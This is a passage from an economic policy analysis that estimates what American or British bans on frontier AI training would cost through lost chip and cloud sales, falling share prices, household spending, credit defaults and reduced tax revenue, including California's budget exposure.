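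Resale matters more than any other assumption here. Raising the training share from 20% to 40% raises the middle estimate for a freeze from $26 billion to $52 billion, while cutting resale from 90% to zero raises it from $8 billion to $77 billion.

Even with no resale, a freeze would cost Nvidia 18% of its data-centre sales, less than the 25% of AI investment that the earlier illustration assumed a freeze would stop. The formula covers only computing for R&D, whereas the 25% also included data centres for future customers of the models that a freeze would prevent. If those models would have raised the other 70% of Nvidia's data-centre sales by 10% next year, for example, Nvidia would lose another $30 billion, bringing the middle estimate for a freeze to $69 billion. A narrow ban would not prevent this growth, because it lets companies train next year's models under licence.

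Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making the product, so losing $39 billion of sales would reduce its gross profit by about $29 billion. Much of that profit is American income, even though Asian factories make most of the chips. Trade statistics may include Nvidia's margin in the price of an imported server, in which case the earlier range for domestic content is too low for estimating lost national income.

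### Customers at home and abroad

The five laboratories all belong to American companies, so an American freeze could reach nearly all of the exposed $129 billion, depending on how Congress worded it. By Epoch AI's approximation, about 70% of the hyperscalers' capital spending is in the United States. If frontier R&D is split the same way and the law covers only training done in the United States, the middle estimate for a freeze falls from $39 billion to $27 billion, before any company moves its training abroad. If the law binds American companies wherever they operate, the estimate stays at $39 billion.

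Nvidia could keep selling to foreign laboratories under either wording, unless the government also restricted exports. Some of those laboratories might buy chips that American ones no longer wanted, which would count as resale in the formula but would also help other countries catch up. The biggest group of potential buyers is in China, where Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing in its latest forecast, according to secwatch.observer. Foreign demand for training therefore offers Nvidia little protection at present.

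A British freeze would hardly affect the chip industry. If 2% of the five laboratories' R&D computing took place in Britain, Nvidia would lose about $0.8 billion a year under the same assumptions as before, and nearly all of that loss would fall on the United States. Britain would lose the income of firms that house and power the machines. Google DeepMind gets its computing from its parent company, so no British cloud provider would lose it as a customer.

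### Cloud contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic

Cloud companies' losses can be estimated from the rent that the laboratories pay them. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If 60% of this $90 billion is for R&D, a freeze would put $32 billion a year of rent at risk, a compute cap $43 billion and a narrow ban $5 billion. If cloud companies could rent half of the affected machines to other customers at the same price, each figure would halve. These losses should not be added to Nvidia's, because cloud companies use the rent to pay for the chips.

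The exposure is smaller as a share of the whole cloud business. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 65% of the world's cloud market, and Carpinelli and colleagues think conventional services such as web hosting and databases probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue. Google could also move machines from Google DeepMind to its cloud customers, who already use about half of its AI computing. Specialist firms that rent out little besides AI chips are more exposed.

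Long contracts would delay the cloud companies' losses. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $417 billion is for deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years, and the rest is for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Forlini also lists up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX and $125.2 billion of lease payments for data centres that Anthropic will control itself. Downing's article puts the company's chip contracts at about $800 billion. That figure may include the SpaceX deals and the leases, since adding them to Forlini's total gives roughly the same number.

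OpenAI's commitments are similar in size. In autumn 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and newspapers reported a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion. OpenAI has since renegotiated its relationship with Microsoft and signed another agreement with Amazon, so these figures may be out of date.

If the contracts have no exemption for a change in the law, the laboratories would still owe rent when they could no longer train, so they would bear the loss first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so it could owe fixed payments while its income fell. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, which suggests that it could pay for its current capacity by selling inference.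 That may not be true of later commitments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest laboratories plan infrastructure costing far more than their current profits. They would have to borrow or sell shares to pay for it, and investors might refuse after a ban. If they did, the cloud companies and their lenders would bear the loss.

A payment from an American laboratory to an American cloud company is a transfer within the country. The contracts determine which company loses, but the national loss depends on whether anyone finds another good use for the machines.

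### Why scarcity reduces the loss

Someone would probably find a use for the chips at the moment. Hourly rental prices for AI chips had already risen by about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI wrote about the laboratories' share in May. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough computing to meet demand, even with nearly $700 billion of capital spending. xAI, now part of SpaceX, recently rented Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another site for up to $15 billion a year. The deal shows that a very large site can find a new tenant quickly, but this tenant was a frontier laboratory, which would itself need less computing under a freeze.

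A freeze that ended 60% of the five laboratories' R&D would release about 14% of the world's AI computing (38% × 60% × 60%). Other uses would have to grow by 16% to fill the gap. The price drop needed for this depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price drops by 1%. Prices would fall by about 14% with an elasticity of 1 and by about 26% with an elasticity of 0.5, and the larger fall would roughly cancel the 30% increase. Cloud companies would lose rental income from the lower price, but users would save that money. Where both are American, much of this loss is therefore also a transfer.

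The true elasticity may be above 1. Axios reports that computing costs are falling but total spending is rising, because use is growing faster. But some of that growth came from better models that could do more kinds of work, and a freeze would stop further improvement. Past growth in use therefore probably overstates how much a price cut alone would increase demand for inference.

Resale also helps cloud companies more than it helps Nvidia, because a cloud company that moves an old training chip to inference may no longer need to buy a new one. Based on the laboratories' holdings at the end of 2025, a freeze would release chips equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s. The world's stock tripled that year to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an increase of about 13 million, or more than a million a month. The released chips would therefore equal about two months of new supply. Nvidia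 can still sell everything it makes if unmet demand exceeds that amount, but otherwise its orders will fall until demand catches up.

### What happened when Washington restricted the H20

American export controls offer a partial test. In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. The next month Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and $2.5 billion of orders it had been unable to ship. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

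Total sales still rose that quarter, from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion. Without the restriction they might have been about $55 billion, so the loss was around 15%. Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, so resale made up for only 8% of the expected loss. A formula that assumed almost no resale would therefore have been about right for the first few months.

The loss was soon hard to see in Nvidia's total sales, which reached $57.0 billion one quarter later and $68.1 billion the quarter after that. By the quarter to October 2026 they had risen another 70% to $115.8 billion, and Nvidia's forecasts still included no data-centre computing sales to China. Nvidia might have sold even more without the restriction, but its growth suggests that a company can lose a large market and keep growing if other customers want more than it can supply.

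Resale should be faster under a training ban than under the H20 restriction, because Nvidia had made the H20 for one country, whereas the chips that American laboratories use for training can also run models for almost anyone. But the laboratories' race to build better models created part of the demand that made up for the lost Chinese sales, and a freeze or a cap would directly weaken that demand.

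The H20 charge also shows why notice matters. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter. If a sudden freeze made 9% of them unnecessary, $35 billion of components and factory capacity would need another use. With a year's notice, Nvidia could let some commitments expire and redirect others to chips better suited to inference.

A ban would hurt the industry more if it came after supply had caught up with demand. If the largest cloud companies' capital spending peaks around the end of 2026, as Goldman Sachs expects, it could be because they have built enough capacity. Idle training chips would then compete with idle inference chips, and prices could fall a long way without attracting many new users. If only 20% of the unwanted capacity found buyers, the same freeze would cost Nvidia $62 billion a year, compared with $8 billion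 in a tight market.

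## Estimating the fall in share prices and its effect on spending and credit

A frontier freeze might reduce Nvidia's data-centre sales by about 9%, but its share price could fall by much more. Shareholders pay for decades of expected profit, and a ban would mostly reduce profits in later years. Suppose a company earns $5 a share this year, investors want a return of 8%, and they expect profit to grow by 4% a year for ever. A share is then worth 5/(0.08 − 0.04), or $125. If a ban lowers expected growth to 3%, the share is worth $100, a fall of 20%, even though this year's profit is the same. If interest rates also drop because AI companies borrow less, and investors accept a return of 7.5%, the share is worth $111, a fall of only 11%.

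Adding the fall in share prices to lost output would count the same profits twice. The fall still needs its own estimate because households, lenders and other companies change their behaviour when share prices drop.

### How much of the market depends on AI

The Standard and Poor's 500 (S&P 500), an index of about 500 large companies, is the usual measure of American share prices. Bianco (2026) calculated in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the index's value in October 2026. Of the past booms Bianco compared, only the nineteenth-century railways were more concentrated. Ten AI-related companies account for more than half of the nearly $32 trillion that the index gained between the release of ChatGPT and 3 November 2026, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported in 凤凰网's *32万亿美元真相* (2026).

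Bianco's definition is broad. It includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment, and the largest technology companies earn much of their money from shopping, advertising and office software. The 49% therefore shows how much of the market a ban might affect, and the estimator still has to judge how far those shares would fall:

fall in index = 0.49 × fall in AI shares + 0.51 × fall in other shares

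If AI shares fell by 30% and other shares held steady, the index would fall by about 15%. Bianco found that the two groups had recently moved in slightly opposite directions, so other shares might hold steady or even rise, although investors tend to sell both in a panic.

### From share prices to household spending

People spend more of their income when their shares gain value and less when their shares lose value. Economists call this the wealth effect. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021) estimated it in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* by comparing American areas whose residents owned different amounts of shares. When the market rose, employment and pay grew in the areas with more share wealth, in businesses that sell locally but not in those that sell nationally. This pattern implies that each extra dollar of share wealth raises annual spending by 3.2 cents.

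Other estimates are lower. Menzie Chinn uses 2.6 cents, a Federal Reserve estimate for 2019, in Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). The estimate for 2000 was 3.4 cents, and Fed economists attribute the decline to the growing concentration of wealth. The richest 10% of households own about 88% of shares and funds, according to *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* (Carbonaro, 2026), and rich people change their spending less when their wealth changes. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute uses 2 cents.

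One much higher figure, 5 cents of spending per dollar of stock wealth, is probably a mistake. Fortune's *It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy* attributes it to Oxford Economics, but also gives the same estimate as a 0.05% rise in spending for each 1% rise in stock wealth. The two are equal only if households' shares are worth one year of consumption. They are worth about twice that, so the second version equals 2 to 3 cents per dollar.

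Jason Furman argues that the effect has been only 1 cent on the dollar since the pandemic, because consumption is not an unusually high share of GDP despite the enormous gains in share prices. *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) defends the conventional 3 cents. It suggests that official consumption may miss some of the effect, because households think of buying a home as spending, whereas the national accounts treat it as investment. A low figure fits 2022 better, when Americans' shareholdings fell by a quarter relative to GDP yet consumption kept growing (The Economist, *Rich and retail investors keep pouring cash into stocks*). A central figure of 2 cents, with a range of 1 to 3, seems reasonable.

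The other input is the value of the shares that American households own. Baker's calculation implies $80 trillion for the whole market, but foreigners own part of that. Bivens puts household holdings at about $40 trillion. The calculations below assume $50 trillion:

lost spending = $50 trillion × fall in share prices × cents per dollar

Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, combine data on household wealth, exposure to shares, and spending per dollar of stock wealth. They treat a fall of 25% or more as a serious risk, and the S&P 500 has had five falls of more than 25% since the middle of the last century. They find that total consumption responds more strongly to the stock market than it used to. This can be true even if spending per dollar of stock wealth has declined, because households now own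 more shares. They project the effects of market falls of 25%, 35% and 50%, and conclude that the drop in consumption would be large by historical standards and enough to matter for the business cycle.

The table applies the simpler formula to the same three falls. Percentages are shares of annual consumer spending, which is about $22.5 trillion.

| Fall in share prices | Household wealth lost | Spending lost at 1 cent | At 2 cents | At 3 cents |
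|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $12.5 trillion | $125 billion (0.6%) | $250 billion (1.1%) | $375 billion (1.7%) |
| 35% | $17.5 trillion | $175 billion (0.8%) | $350 billion (1.6%) | $525 billion (2.3%) |
| 50% | $25 trillion | $250 billion (1.1%) | $500 billion (2.2%) | $750 billion (3.3%) |

A ban that only stopped share prices from rising would still reduce spending relative to a baseline in which they rise every year. Real household wealth grew by 5% in 2025. Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) that if wealth stayed flat in 2026, GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower.

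Multiplying lost wealth by the cents of spending lost per dollar also ignores how the rest of the economy would respond. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) includes that response by using the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the economy. In the simulation, building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, and construction and the rise in share prices together had raised it by about 0.6%. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, well short of a recession. An estimate that already counts lost investment should add only the part due to share prices, about half of the 0.6%, or $100 billion a year.

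In the simulation, the Federal Reserve adjusts interest rates by its usual rule, which cushions the fall. The simulation is little guide to what would happen in a panic. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn also expects growth to stay positive after a reversal, but warns that disorderly markets would make people more uncertain and reduce demand further. Companies outside AI might also postpone investment. In Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026), an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank said that a manufacturer who felt pessimistic about the economy might hesitate to buy robots.

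### Borrowing costs and defaults

Share prices affect borrowing costs because shareholders lose money before lenders do. If a company has $20 billion of debt and its shares are worth $80 billion, its assets can lose most of their value before the lenders lose anything. If the shares drop to $10 billion, a much smaller further loss would reach the lenders, so they will charge more or refuse to lend. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may also have to sell them quickly to repay it, which pushes prices down further. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the Bank of England saw a significant increase in this kind of borrowing in July.

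AI companies themselves are borrowing much more than before. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It puts their potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, but this includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, so only part of it is money already lent (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026).

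The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that then buys its chips. If the buyer fails, the chipmaker loses both the investment and a customer. The Bank worries mainly that these connections make trouble in one market more likely to spread to others.

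Hyperscalers could repay most of their bonds from their other businesses, so the first defaults after a freeze would probably come from smaller companies that build data centres for AI tenants. TeraWulf, Applied Digital and similar developers had sold more than $43 billion of high-yield bonds in 2026 by 13 October, compared with $8.5 billion in all of 2025 and none before that, according to 凤凰网. If a third of the 2026 bonds defaulted and lenders recovered 60 cents on the dollar, they would lose about $6 billion. The financial system could easily absorb that loss, but the danger would be much greater if lenders could not tell who had taken the losses and cut credit to everyone.

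The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand* considers a broad financial crisis unlikely because debt has played a smaller part in this boom than in the housing bubble of the 2000s. That argument is getting weaker as the boom relies more on debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with outside investors financing about half, mostly through loans and bonds. A ban in 2029 could therefore put much more debt at risk than one in 2027.

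In an IMF scenario from October 2025 that combines the effects on spending and credit, a moderate correction in AI shares and tighter financial conditions reduce global growth by 0.4% relative to the baseline. The IMF thinks American shares are about half as overvalued as in the dot-com boom, but the market is now worth 226% of annual output, compared with 132% in 2001, so a smaller percentage fall would do more damage. The 0.4% is a useful check on estimates of an American ban's effect, though in the scenario investors lose faith in AI profits, and a ban could leave existing profits intact.

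### The Bayesian Investor model of a pause

Hardly anyone has modelled how share prices would react to a halt. An investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor modelled one in May 2026, partly to decide whether to sell AI shares. In the scenario, an international agency severely limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and progress in AI capabilities slows to a fifth of its normal speed. Regulation then holds progress to half its unrestricted rate. The S&P 500 drops 27.8% immediately and is still 17.6% down after a year.

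| Sector | Assumed value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Other companies | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

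The model's output lists an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion, which is impossible because the whole market is worth $72 trillion and falls by $20.02 trillion in the same output. The $839.51 trillion is 7.5 times the model's present value of lost AI revenue, $111.93 trillion, so the model probably multiplies that sum by a price-to-sales ratio. Investors apply such ratios to one year's revenue. A present value already includes revenue from every future year, so multiplying it counts the same revenue several times, and much of that revenue would have gone on costs. The $839 trillion figure is therefore unusable. The $20 trillion figure is the sum of the sector losses in the table and does not seem to depend on it.

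The model also makes some extreme assumptions: without a pause, economic growth rises to 30% a year by 2040 and AI revenue reaches about $200 trillion, roughly six times today's American GDP. The blogger describes this growth path as more a guess at what investors will predict in 2028 than a forecast. If investors do not expect such growth, today's share prices do not include the resulting profits, and a ban cannot remove them. The sensitivity tests vary how central AI is to growth and how much its value depends on new training runs, but not the 30% growth rate. The immediate fall in share prices is 18.9% with low values for both and 35.9% with high values.

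In the model, the index falls almost as much for a one-year pause (27.5%) as for a four-year one (29.6%). But if the company in the first example earned $5 a share for two extra years before its profit started to grow again, its shares would lose only about 7%. Fast-growing AI companies would lose more, but a one-year delay should still cost much less than a four-year one. The model therefore probably overstates the cost of a two-year halt that investors believe will end on time.

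The model also describes an international pause rather than a national ban. Under a national ban, foreign laboratories could keep training, so American laboratories might lose customers to them, and chipmakers might sell a little more abroad. The model could therefore understate the fall for laboratories and overstate it for chipmakers.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

American share prices reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell sharply during November. On 3 November, Democrats won control of Congress and voters passed most of 41 ballot measures to slow the building of data centres. The next day the S&P 500 rose by 1.6%, but the power company Vistra fell by 14% and Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, fell by 13% (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). Shares in some of the large companies that pay for data centres also rose.

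The fall spread on 5 November, when the S&P 500 closed down 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq down 5.5%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). American shares lost about $3 trillion. During the day AMD and Micron were down about 15% and Nvidia almost 9%, while four of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose. Almazora (2026), in *Markets plunge*, reports that investors feared the Democrats' gains would slow the building of data centres. The election was probably not the only cause. EconoTimes also mentions doubts about AI valuations, and Gioino mentions weak earnings at technology companies and falls in Asian markets overnight.

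Over the two days together, the S&P 500 fell by about 3%. This was a reaction to a greater chance of restrictions, so the effect of certain restrictions would be larger:

effect of the policy = observed fall / increase in its probability

If the election made severe limits on data centres 30 percentage points more likely and explains the whole 3% fall, the limits themselves would lower the index by 10%. If it made them only 10 points more likely, they would lower it by 30%. Nobody knows how much the election changed the probability, so the episode is compatible with both mild and severe estimates. Limits on construction would also affect different companies from a freeze on training. They could make existing data centres more valuable, whereas a freeze on training would take away some of those data centres' tenants.

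The falls later in November are weaker evidence about the effect of policy, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal over personal relationships. Marketplace reported on 17 November that the S&P 500 was about 5% below its October high. By 20 November it was nearly 12% below, according to Carbonaro, so more than half of the fall came about two weeks after the election. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November. Because Nvidia made up about 8% of the index, its fall accounted for nearly 4 of the 12 percentage points.

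Nvidia's shares rose by 31.5% on the day Huang returned and fell by 5.9% the next, which left them about 35% below their October level. Meta and Alphabet had each lost about a quarter of their value by 20 November without a comparable scandal. Huang's departure therefore explains only part of the decline in AI shares, and fears about data centres and high valuations may explain much of the rest. The 3% fall on 4 and 5 November is the better estimate of the effect of policy alone.

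So far the damage outside the stock market looks small. Chinn estimated that the $3 trillion loss would reduce consumption by about $80 billion a year, or 0.4%, at 2.6 cents per dollar lost. At the end of the month, the Bank of England noted some amplification within markets but limited spillovers between them. Financial markets can evidently withstand a 12% fall in the S&P 500, though a sudden ban could cause a larger one.

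### Estimates for the three bans

The table shows assumed falls in share prices under an indefinite American ban, after the first panic has passed. For a freeze, the assumed fall in AI shares is close to what Alphabet and Meta lost in the autumn and somewhat less than what most AI sectors lose after a year in the Bayesian Investor model.

| | Narrow ban | Frontier freeze | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
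| Fall in AI shares | 5% | 25% | 35% |
| Fall in other shares | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 2% | 14% | 20% |
| Household wealth lost | $1.2 trillion | $6.9 trillion | $9.9 trillion |
| Spending lost per year at 2 cents | $25 billion | $138 billion | $197 billion |
| Range at 1 to 3 cents | $12–37 billion | $69–207 billion | $99–296 billion |

The central estimate of lost spending under a freeze is more than twice the $60 billion of output lost through lower investment. Output would fall by less than spending, because some of the lost spending would have gone on imports and lower interest rates would encourage other spending. Furman's simulation suggests an effect of about $100 billion if all AI share gains were lost. A narrow ban could cost nearly as much as a freeze if investors had been expecting superintelligence.

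A British ban would barely move share prices, because Google DeepMind is a small part of Alphabet. An American ban would hurt British savers more than a British ban would. For every £100 billion of American AI shares that British residents own, a 25% fall in price after such a ban would cost them £25 billion and reduce their annual spending by about £0.5 billion.

### Transfers, early corrections and notice

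Part of what shareholders lose when share prices fall is a transfer to other people. *On the Money* (Baker, 2026) argues that share prices mainly reflect expected profits after tax, so they usually rise because investors expect companies to gain at the expense of workers or taxpayers. If a ban stops an AI company from charging its customers more, the customers keep money that would have gone to shareholders. Young people saving for retirement can also buy shares more cheaply from older people. Baker's argument is weaker for AI than for most industries, because much of the expected profit would come from new services, and customers also lose if a ban prevents those services. The government would also collect less tax on capital gains.

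Another part of the fall in share prices may be a correction that would have come anyway. Bivens considers a return of the market's price-earnings ratio from 40 to 30, which would cut prices by a quarter and household wealth by about $10 trillion. Suppose that without a ban there is a 40% chance that shares will fall by 25% next year, and that otherwise they will stay level. The expected fall without a ban is then 10%. If a ban brings a fall of 14% and no later correction, only 4 points of it are due to the ban. An early correction could also reduce the eventual damage, since companies and investors would have had less time to borrow. According to Gioino, some analysts made a similar argument in November, saying that political opposition might deflate an AI bubble without bursting it.

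Advance notice would not prevent the fall, but it could reduce forced selling and defaults. In the Bayesian Investor model, companies outside AI lose 12% at first, or about $4 trillion, and regain nearly all of it within a year. The blogger assumes that markets briefly overreact because investors become more cautious and have to repay loans. A government could limit this panic by publishing exactly which models and training runs stay legal. A phased ban would give companies more time to adapt, but only if investors trusted the timetable. Months of argument over the rules could cause repeated falls like those in November.

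Central banks could also cut interest rates, as the IMF recommends for a sharp AI correction. They would have less room to cut while energy prices keep inflation high, although lower spending would reduce inflation. Rate cuts would help companies that can still borrow, but a data-centre developer with a large bond due the month after a sudden ban might find no lender at any interest rate. With a year's notice, it could sell the site, lease it to companies that run inference, or agree new terms with its creditors.

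## Estimating the change in tax revenue

A fall in share prices would reduce tax receipts within months, because American technology companies pay many employees partly in shares. Receipts from wage taxes would fall next, as companies cut jobs. Corporate tax receipts could rise at first and fall later, and receipts from local taxes on data centres would probably change last. The lost tax is already part of the lost income, but a finance ministry still has to plan for it.

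### How quickly each tax responds

Much of the share pay consists of restricted stock units, which employees often receive in monthly or quarterly instalments. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, each instalment is taxed as ordinary income, valued at the share price on the day the employee receives it. The employer usually sells some of the shares and sends the money to the state and federal governments as withheld tax. If the share price halves in January, the tax on February's instalment halves too.

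Capital gains tax revenue changes more slowly because shareholders owe nothing until they sell. According to the Pacific Research Institute's *Stock Market Volatility Is a Growing Threat to California's Upcoming Budget* (2026), growth in California's income tax revenue follows the Nasdaq index with a lag of about 10 months.

Tax revenue from ordinary wages falls when companies lay people off or stop hiring. Construction workers pay Social Security tax on nearly all of their earnings, but top researchers pay it only up to a ceiling, so most of the tax lost on researchers' pay is income tax.

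A ban can raise corporate tax revenue at first, because American companies can deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a company has $20 billion of profit before buying $15 billion of servers. It pays the 21% federal rate on the remaining $5 billion, or about $1 billion. If a ban leads the company to cancel the purchase, it pays 21% of the full $20 billion, or $4.2 billion. The government gains about $3.2 billion that year but loses 21% of whatever the servers would have earned later. If the servers would have earned just enough to cover their cost, including financing, the gain and the loss cancel out over time.

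Local governments collect property tax on data centres every year and sales tax, where it applies, when companies buy equipment. Data centres helped Loudoun County, Virginia, lower residents' tax burdens in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). A ban would leave existing buildings on the tax roll, but a county that also taxes servers would collect less as the servers aged if companies did not replace them. Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, so they would lose no sales tax when purchases stopped. Applying the standard sales tax rate to all cancelled equipment would therefore greatly overstate the lost revenue.

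### California's exposure

California is the best-documented case. Stock pay at its large technology companies supplied about 10% of income tax withholding in 2025, up from just over 6% three years earlier, CalMatters reported. The share has since risen to about 13%, or roughly $14 billion a year, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026). That figure covers ten companies and does not yet include Anthropic. Most of the increase comes from higher share prices, as Bay Area technology employment has been falling. A fall in share prices could therefore deprive the state of much of this revenue even if companies laid no one off.

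If AI shares fell as assumed earlier and employees received the same number of shares, the state would lose $0.7 billion a year of this withholding under a narrow ban, $3.5 billion under a frontier freeze and $4.9 billion under a compute cap. The loss would shrink over a few years because companies usually set new awards in dollars, so they would grant more shares at the lower price.

The federal government would lose more than the state. If employers withhold about 10% of stock pay for the state, a $3.5 billion state loss implies $35 billion less stock pay. At the top federal rate of 37%, that pay would have raised $13 billion. But companies deduct stock pay from their taxable profits, so those profits would be $35 billion higher. This would bring in up to $7 billion of extra corporate tax, leaving a net federal loss of about $6 billion.

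Stock pay is only the part of market-dependent pay that analysts can measure directly. In the last quarter of 2022, when the market was down, California's income tax withholding was nearly $3 billion lower than a year earlier. Lower stock pay at the large companies explained little of that drop, and jobs and wages had hardly changed. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office suspects that other kinds of pay also depend on the market in ways its data do not capture. It found that major downturns have cut the state's income tax revenue by 30% for three years, while small, short ones typically had little lasting effect (Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy & Taxes Blog* (2026)).

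The state expected to collect $152.4 billion of personal income tax in 2025–26, so a 30% drop would be about $46 billion a year. The S&P 500 lost nearly half its value in the dot-com crash, so if revenue fell in proportion to share prices, the 14% fall assumed for a freeze would cost California about $13 billion a year. That is probably too high, since smaller falls in share prices seem to reduce revenue by disproportionately less. The Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks that a decline like 2022's would add only $2 billion to the state's deficit. But the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) warned in May that even a repeat of 2022 could quickly push the budget into deep deficit, and that a repeat of the dot-com bust could reduce revenue by $100 billion.

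The latest outlook from California's Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), includes a scenario in which share prices peak at the end of 2026 and crash during 2027. Annual deficits then exceed $30 billion, more than the state's reserves and borrowing could cover. The crash accounts for only part of this, because California would have a deficit anyway. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) gives figures of $35 billion a year by 2028–29 with a crash and $15 billion without one, a difference of about $20 billion. The loss would be larger compared with a continued boom, because the LAO deliberately set its main forecast below the recent trend as a precaution.

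### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). California's Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO) estimates that the listing brought the state about $1 billion in one-time withholding on stock pay. At a withholding rate of 10%, that is about $10 billion of pay, less than 1% of the company's value.

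*California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives three reasons why listings now yield less tax than people expect. Employees at some companies owe tax when their shares vest, even if the company has not listed. Other employees have already sold shares in tender offers, which are sales that a company arranges while still private. Wealthy shareholders can borrow against their shares instead of selling them.

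More revenue should follow as Anthropic's employees receive further shares and its investors sell theirs. A ban in 2027 would put that revenue at risk, along with revenue from companies that have not yet gone public. It would not affect the $1 billion already received. An estimate should not include a similar sum every year.

### Why last year's receipts are the wrong baseline

*The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), the May outlook from the Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), expected income tax revenue to fall from $152.4 billion in 2025–26 to $141.1 billion in 2027–28 without a ban. Anyone who compared receipts after a ban with those of 2025–26 would attribute to the ban an $11 billion drop that the LAO already expected.

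Capital gains are especially unreliable. When California raised its revenue forecast, it attributed $21.2 billion of the increase in expected income tax to capital gains and $13.3 billion to withholding. In another forecast, it expected gains to fall by 13% in 2026 from "unsustainably high levels" the year before. Federal receipts have also been volatile, rising from 17.5% of GDP in 1992 to 20.8% in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, and then dropping, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

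A ban will cost a government more if it has committed boom revenue to permanent programmes, though much of the extra cost will be due to those commitments. The LAO recommends putting any further windfall into reserves or using it to repay budgetary debt, which would also be sensible preparation for a ban.

### Turning lost income into lost revenue

The simplest method splits the lost income by type and applies a tax rate to each part:

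lost revenue = (lost pay × tax rate on pay) + (lost capital income × tax rate on capital income)

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) provides federal tax rates that can be used in this estimate. The average household paid 20.6% of its income in federal tax in 2022, and the richest fifth paid 25.9%. For capital income from AI, the paper estimates a rate of about 15%, based on two kinds of income. The rate on new investments that earn just enough to cover their financing is about 10%, which is low mostly because the tax code treats equipment generously. The rate on existing assets and unusually high profits is 28%, which combines the 21% corporate tax with an effective 9% tax on capital gains. The paper assumes that half of the income is of each kind, for an average of 19%, and reduces this to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

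The example below applies these rates to the $60 billion of output that a frontier freeze would cost each year through lower investment. The division of the $60 billion is an assumption.

| Type of income | Lost income | Federal tax rate | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of engineers and researchers | $25 billion | 25.9% | $6.5 billion |
| Pay of builders and other workers | $15 billion | 20.6% | $3.1 billion |
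| Profits and other capital income | $20 billion | 15% | $3.0 billion |
| Total | $60 billion | 21% | $12.6 billion |

With the same mix of income, a narrow ban would reduce tax revenue by $2.5 billion and a compute cap would reduce it by $20 billion. The loss from a freeze varies only moderately with the tax rate on capital income. It is $10.8 billion at 6%, the CBO's rate for new equipment, and $15.2 billion at 28%. State and local taxes might add another $5 billion to the loss.

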